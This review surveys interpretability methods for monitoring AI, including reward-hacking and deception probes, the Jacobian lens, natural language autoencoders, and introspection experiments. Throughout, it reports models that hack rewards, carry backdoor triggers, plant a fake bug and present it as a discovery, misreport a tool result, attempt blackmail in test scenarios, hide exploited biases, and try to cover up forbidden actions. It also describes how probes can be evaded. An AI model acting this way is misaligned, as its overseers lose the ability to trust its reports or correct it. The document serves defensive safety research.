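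When hacking is this common, false alarms are a much smaller problem. If half of all attempts involved hacking, and a probe caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

Goodfire used simple artificial examples of code to find a direction for reward hacking by the difference-of-means method. To find out what it represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer manufacturers designing machines that are fast only during a speed test. This suggests that the direction represents something broader than a style of code. It is weaker evidence that the direction distinguishes cheating from discussing cheating, since both would activate it. Goel and colleagues found a difference between acting on a concept and discussing it among the desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5, where only one of several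 made the model act on desperation.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch some cases that monitors reading the chain of thought miss, and that they work on tasks unlike those in their training data. The first result matters more to a company choosing between monitors. When a simple program can check whether a model has cheated, for example by comparing its work with the answer key, a probe adds little.

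A signal can accompany reward hacking without causing it. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studies an earlier state, in which the model represents that its task is going badly. The paper identifies this state without using any examples of hacking, then uses steering to test whether it leads to hacking, and concludes that it does. A monitor for this state could give a warning before the model cheats, but it might also raise many false alarms, because models presumably often recover from difficulties honestly.

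### Finding trustworthy examples of deception

Experts can usually agree on whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, but deception is much harder to label because the label depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, and argues that researchers do not yet have the clear examples needed to test a detector for it.

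Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. It then built probes from simple pairs of texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. These probes predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. But the models had been taught a fixed response to a trigger, so their apparent deception may be a learned reflex rather than a plan to influence what someone believes. The probes' success may not carry over to a model that works out for itself when to deceive.

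Other examples are role-play. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B. McKenzie and colleagues cite that work as showing that probes can detect deception across varied datasets. In one of the study's tests, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha that receives an inside tip. If the bot trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Smith and colleagues ask whether a model that denies having it is deceiving anyone, or is writing a dishonest trader's lines for a user who knows the story is invented.

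Smith and colleagues found signs of the second possibility in MASK, a benchmark of lying. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to reassure the US president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false reassurance but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. This evidence is only suggestive, because asking the question may have made the models suspicious.

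A probe trained on role-played lies might learn to detect fiction, a dramatic tone or talk of secrets. It could score well on other role-played lies but miss a plain false statement in a business report. The usual controls can rule out some of these explanations, but only if researchers have examples of real deception in undramatic text.

A wrong answer may also be an attempt to refuse. In one dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question, claims to be building a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to mislead the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to refuse while following the format instruction. The earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is consistent with this, since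 steering against a refusal feature restored most of the right answers.

A prompt may even change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it maintained this identity under questioning and was hard to persuade otherwise. If Gemini had come to represent itself as Qwen, its answer was false but not a lie, and a researcher who labelled it deceptive would be training the probe on an honest mistake.

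Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could use cases where the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. That makes the labels clearer, but the probe might learn to recognize words about deception and miss a model that deceives without writing them. They could also train models to deceive, as Cooney did to test lie detectors, but they would then need to show that the model was contradicting what it believes, and that the training had not simply given it a new belief or a reflex.

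Existing deception probes may still work. A probe trained on role-play might detect strategic deception, since classifiers often generalize beyond their training examples, but researchers can't tell whether it does without trustworthy test cases.

### An imperfect but independent signal

Nanda now rejects a common argument he once accepted for expecting highly reliable safeguards from interpretability, which is that a deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. He objects that this holds methods that study only a model's behaviour to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one. Superposition and the errors of current tools make it very hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive plan, even if the model is not trying to hide one. Nanda doubts that either approach can provide high reliability for systems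 far more capable than people without a major breakthrough, but he is less sure what AI systems might achieve if they did the research themselves.

McKenzie and colleagues add that attackers can shape a model's activations to evade a probe, and they advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth using as one of several safeguards. If two monitors each miss 20% of bad cases, together they miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same cases. A mediocre probe can therefore be more valuable than a better monitor that reads the same text as the existing one.

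Some evidence suggests that probes make different mistakes from monitors that read text. Cunningham and colleagues compared how a probe and two text classifiers ranked attempted attacks, and found that the probe agreed less with the larger classifier than the smaller classifier did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe took almost no compute to run. McKenzie and colleagues improved their results by combining a probe with a small language model, even though that model alone was less accurate than the probe. Both studies used conversations that people can read and label. Researchers would need similarly trustworthy examples of strategic deception to find out whether a probe and a monitor of the model's words miss different cases.

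## Reading a frontier model's activations in words

Probes need a concept chosen in advance, and a sparse autoencoder's features still need interpreting. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that instead turn an activation directly into words. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. A natural language autoencoder writes a short description of the activation.

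### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. It works poorly in early layers because later layers change how the stream encodes information. The Jacobian lens converts the activation into the last layer's format before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix.

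To build this conversion, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the stream at one token affects the last layer's stream at that token and every later one. The effects form a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which they average over token positions and a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*zₛ* / ∂*xₜ* for all *s* ≥ *t*

Here *xₜ* is the stream at token *t* in the chosen layer, and *zₛ* is the stream at token *s* after the last layer. To read a new activation *x*, they compute

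softmax(*U* · norm(*Jx*))

where *U* is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. They then list the highest-scoring words.

The average matters because the same direction can have different effects in different prompts. Suppose we slightly strengthen one direction and measure how the scores of three words change.

| Prompt | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
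| Asks how many legs the animal has | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Asks for the animal's name | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks what the animal makes | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On average, this direction raises "spider" the most, so "spider" describes what it represents better than "eight", the label we would choose from the first prompt alone.

### Swapping a thought

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In its middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of activation along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model answered 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

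The swap might have worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model was using "spider" before it had computed the answer.

They also compared the lens with a probe, a difference-of-means direction computed for each middle step. They split each direction into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

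| What the researchers swapped | Share of the probe direction's variance | New answer as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The words' own lens directions | not applicable | 60% |
| The part of the probe that the lens can read | 10% to 15% | 61% |
| The remainder | 85% to 90% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 85% to 90% | 6% |

Most of what this probe found therefore had little effect on the answer except through the part that the lens can read. Lens directions influence the output partly because the method searches for directions that do. That doesn't fully explain this result, because the method searches for directions that make the model produce "ant", and the swap made it produce "6".

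Whether the model uses a concept also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so a correct reading is not evidence that the model is using the concept for the task.

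In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that required an intermediate step, but the model still classified sentiment and answered standard multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. The lens is therefore most informative about reasoning that a monitor of the written chain of thought would miss.

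### What the lens cannot see

Lens directions explain less than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. In roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise, and in the last few they show only the next word. Each direction also stands for a single token, so the basic lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to express. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could misbehave through a well-practised routine that does not involve these directions, much as it continued the Spanish passage without them.

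Some of the noise comes from the averaging, because certain token positions contribute very erratic derivatives. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also uses the method of computing derivatives from another variant, the R-lens. In their tests, it revealed the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

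### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words leaves a lot to the reader's imagination. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained language models to write whole descriptions. Their method uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
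2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, receives the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

They score the result by the share of variance it explains:

1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

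Here *x̂* is the rebuilt activation and *x̄* is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

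### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The training objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores rose. To check the final versions for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

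Even so, many specific claims in the descriptions were false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild most of the activation from the general topic alone, in which case an invented detail would barely affect the reconstruction. The reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

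Claims about the theme of a text were more accurate than claims about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The team therefore looks for recurring themes and does not rely on single statements.

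All these checks concern claims about the text, which a researcher can compare with the text. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, and the training may have influenced them. The prompt for the initial summaries asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", which the team acknowledges introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain. Powerful non-linear probes have a less serious version of this problem.

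One test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained on invented research about biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Anthropic had then trained it to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. AI agents equipped with the autoencoder could discover the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

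However, the verbalizer began as a copy of this same model, so it had already learned the invented research. Some of its success may have come from recalling that research rather than reading it from the activation. The results also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which appeared only in descriptions from just before the midpoint.

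### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The table shows two cases from that audit and a later experiment on the same model. In each, the team checked the descriptions with another method.

| Behaviour | What the descriptions suggested | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English message in Russian | The model took the user for a native Russian speaker long before it replied | The team found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
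| A rigged tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct sum, 491, without mentioning the conflict | The model had already computed 491 and relied on that | Circuit tracing found that it drew more on its own result than on the tool's |
| Asked for an odd number, the model gave an even one after its instructions revealed that even numbers earn a reward | The model knew about the reward | Steering from "reward" to "penalty" made odd answers much more common |

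The Russian case shows the value of a method that needs no labels, because nobody would have thought to train a probe for whether the model believed an English speaker was secretly Russian. The discovery of the faulty training data also strongly supports the method, because that evidence doesn't depend on interpreting activations.

For the steering check, the researchers edited a description, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited version, and used the difference between the activations as a steering direction. They had first tried this on a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's planned rhyme. The steering worked only about half the time, and it might simply have promoted the word "mouse". The reward experiment is more convincing because the edit changed only whether the model would be rewarded or punished, and the model then changed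 its choice of number.

The Jacobian lens also produced suggestive readings from the audit. In one case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to plant a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text mentioned any deception.

Single words can easily mislead, though. In a case much like the one with the rigged tool, the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result arrived. Anthropic attributes this to the model's instructions, which described its tool calls as private. An investigator who saw only the word might have concluded that the model was planning to deceive someone. In the 491 case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer. The team took this to mean that the model had noticed the conflict, not that it had planned a lie.

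### Evaluation awareness that the model did not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. A language model made these judgements, which matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

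By this measure, the model was aware of the test in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, its output never mentioned a test. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

The team could not observe the model's beliefs directly, so they checked whether the measure changed when those beliefs should have changed. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

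The steering check is weaker evidence than the realism check because it adds a direction for "test" to the activations, so it mainly shows that the verbalizer can read that direction. The realism check changes only the prompt. But a model can recognise that a question has the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that it is being tested now, and the team found these cases difficult to separate when grading the descriptions.

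The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In a blackmail scenario like the earlier one with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model mentioned a test more often than the autoencoder detected awareness of one, because the randomly chosen tokens usually missed the relevant passage. The measure is therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

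The lens researchers tested whether recognising a test affects behaviour, using a similar blackmail scenario with Sonnet 4.5. They removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This agrees with the results of Anthropic's earlier steering of the same model. In most responses the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

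### Smaller and larger Claude models

Neither study was designed to measure the effect of model size. Swapping a middle step succeeded in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, the gap is about eight answers, some of which could be due to chance.

The researchers also told the models to think about something, such as citrus fruit, while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed the requested concept more often in the activations of larger models. This could mean that larger models have more control over what they represent, or that the lens works better on them.

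Opus 4.6's activations were harder for the autoencoders to reconstruct than those of Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, yet the descriptions of them did best on four of five tests of known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of model sizes, because they gave each autoencoder a different amount of training. The choice of layer can also make models appear to differ. When they replaced an activation with one rebuilt from the edited rhyme description, Haiku 3.5 consistently switched to "mouse", but Opus 4.6 did not. For Haiku, they used the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

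None of these comparisons includes a model of GPT-2's size, so they do not show whether a small model's activations contain anything these tools can read.

### Asking the model itself

Asking a model what it is thinking would be the simplest way to turn its activations into words, but a model trained on human writing can invent a plausible answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in late 2025), Lindsey therefore added the direction for a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. Lindsey could then check the model's answer against the added concept.

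Some models sometimes detected the added concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best. But the trend across models was complicated and depended on their post-training. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such experiments do not yet establish introspection. For that, they require that the model cannot answer from its input alone, and that it represents its own internal state as such rather than merely being in that state. In one kind of experiment, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, but classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In another, models had to detect that someone had altered their activations, but they could not reliably distinguish this from an altered input, so they may only have been detecting that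 something was unusual.

The lens provides some evidence about how these reports arise. When researchers added the lens direction for "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 read a message about implanted thoughts, the model did not name lightning until it reported a thought. Disabling the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay lens directions between tokens reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. The reports therefore depend on a specific route through the network. This does not meet the second condition, because a model with "lightning" among its active concepts might name it when asked for a thought without representing the fact that it is having one.

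In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models and found messy results. Some models may have learned that an AI should deny having mental states, so their failure to report an injected concept is hard to interpret. Explanations other than introspection could account for much of the apparent success. Shiller concludes that these complications generally undermine the case for introspection but do not settle it.

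The models most likely to have the ability are closed, and nobody outside the leading companies can add a direction to these models' activations. Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers with access to show that their models differ from open-weight ones.

### What outsiders can check

The same problem affects the lens and the autoencoders. Anthropic has released code and trained autoencoders for popular open-weight models, and the J++ lens is available for Qwen3.6 27B, so outside researchers can test how often the methods give false readings. But they cannot check what the descriptions of Opus 4.6 contained, or look for the faulty Russian examples in its training data. Even the behaviour in the odd-number experiment could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface, although customers can send the same prompt.

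In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the outside neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compared the lens results with the theory that the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. They found several close similarities, and their questions led Anthropic to extend its report. Their criticism is useful, but they did not repeat Anthropic's experiments.

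### From complete explanations to investigations

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. For years the team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier.

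One reason to read a model's activations is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Another is that Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they can often make progress on this without a full account of its circuits.

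The autoencoders suit investigations better than routine screening. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training them also takes a lot of computation. The main stage for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) gives a similar assessment of monitoring in general: many of the techniques are new, with poorly understood limits, and some of the most useful ones could stop working as AI develops.
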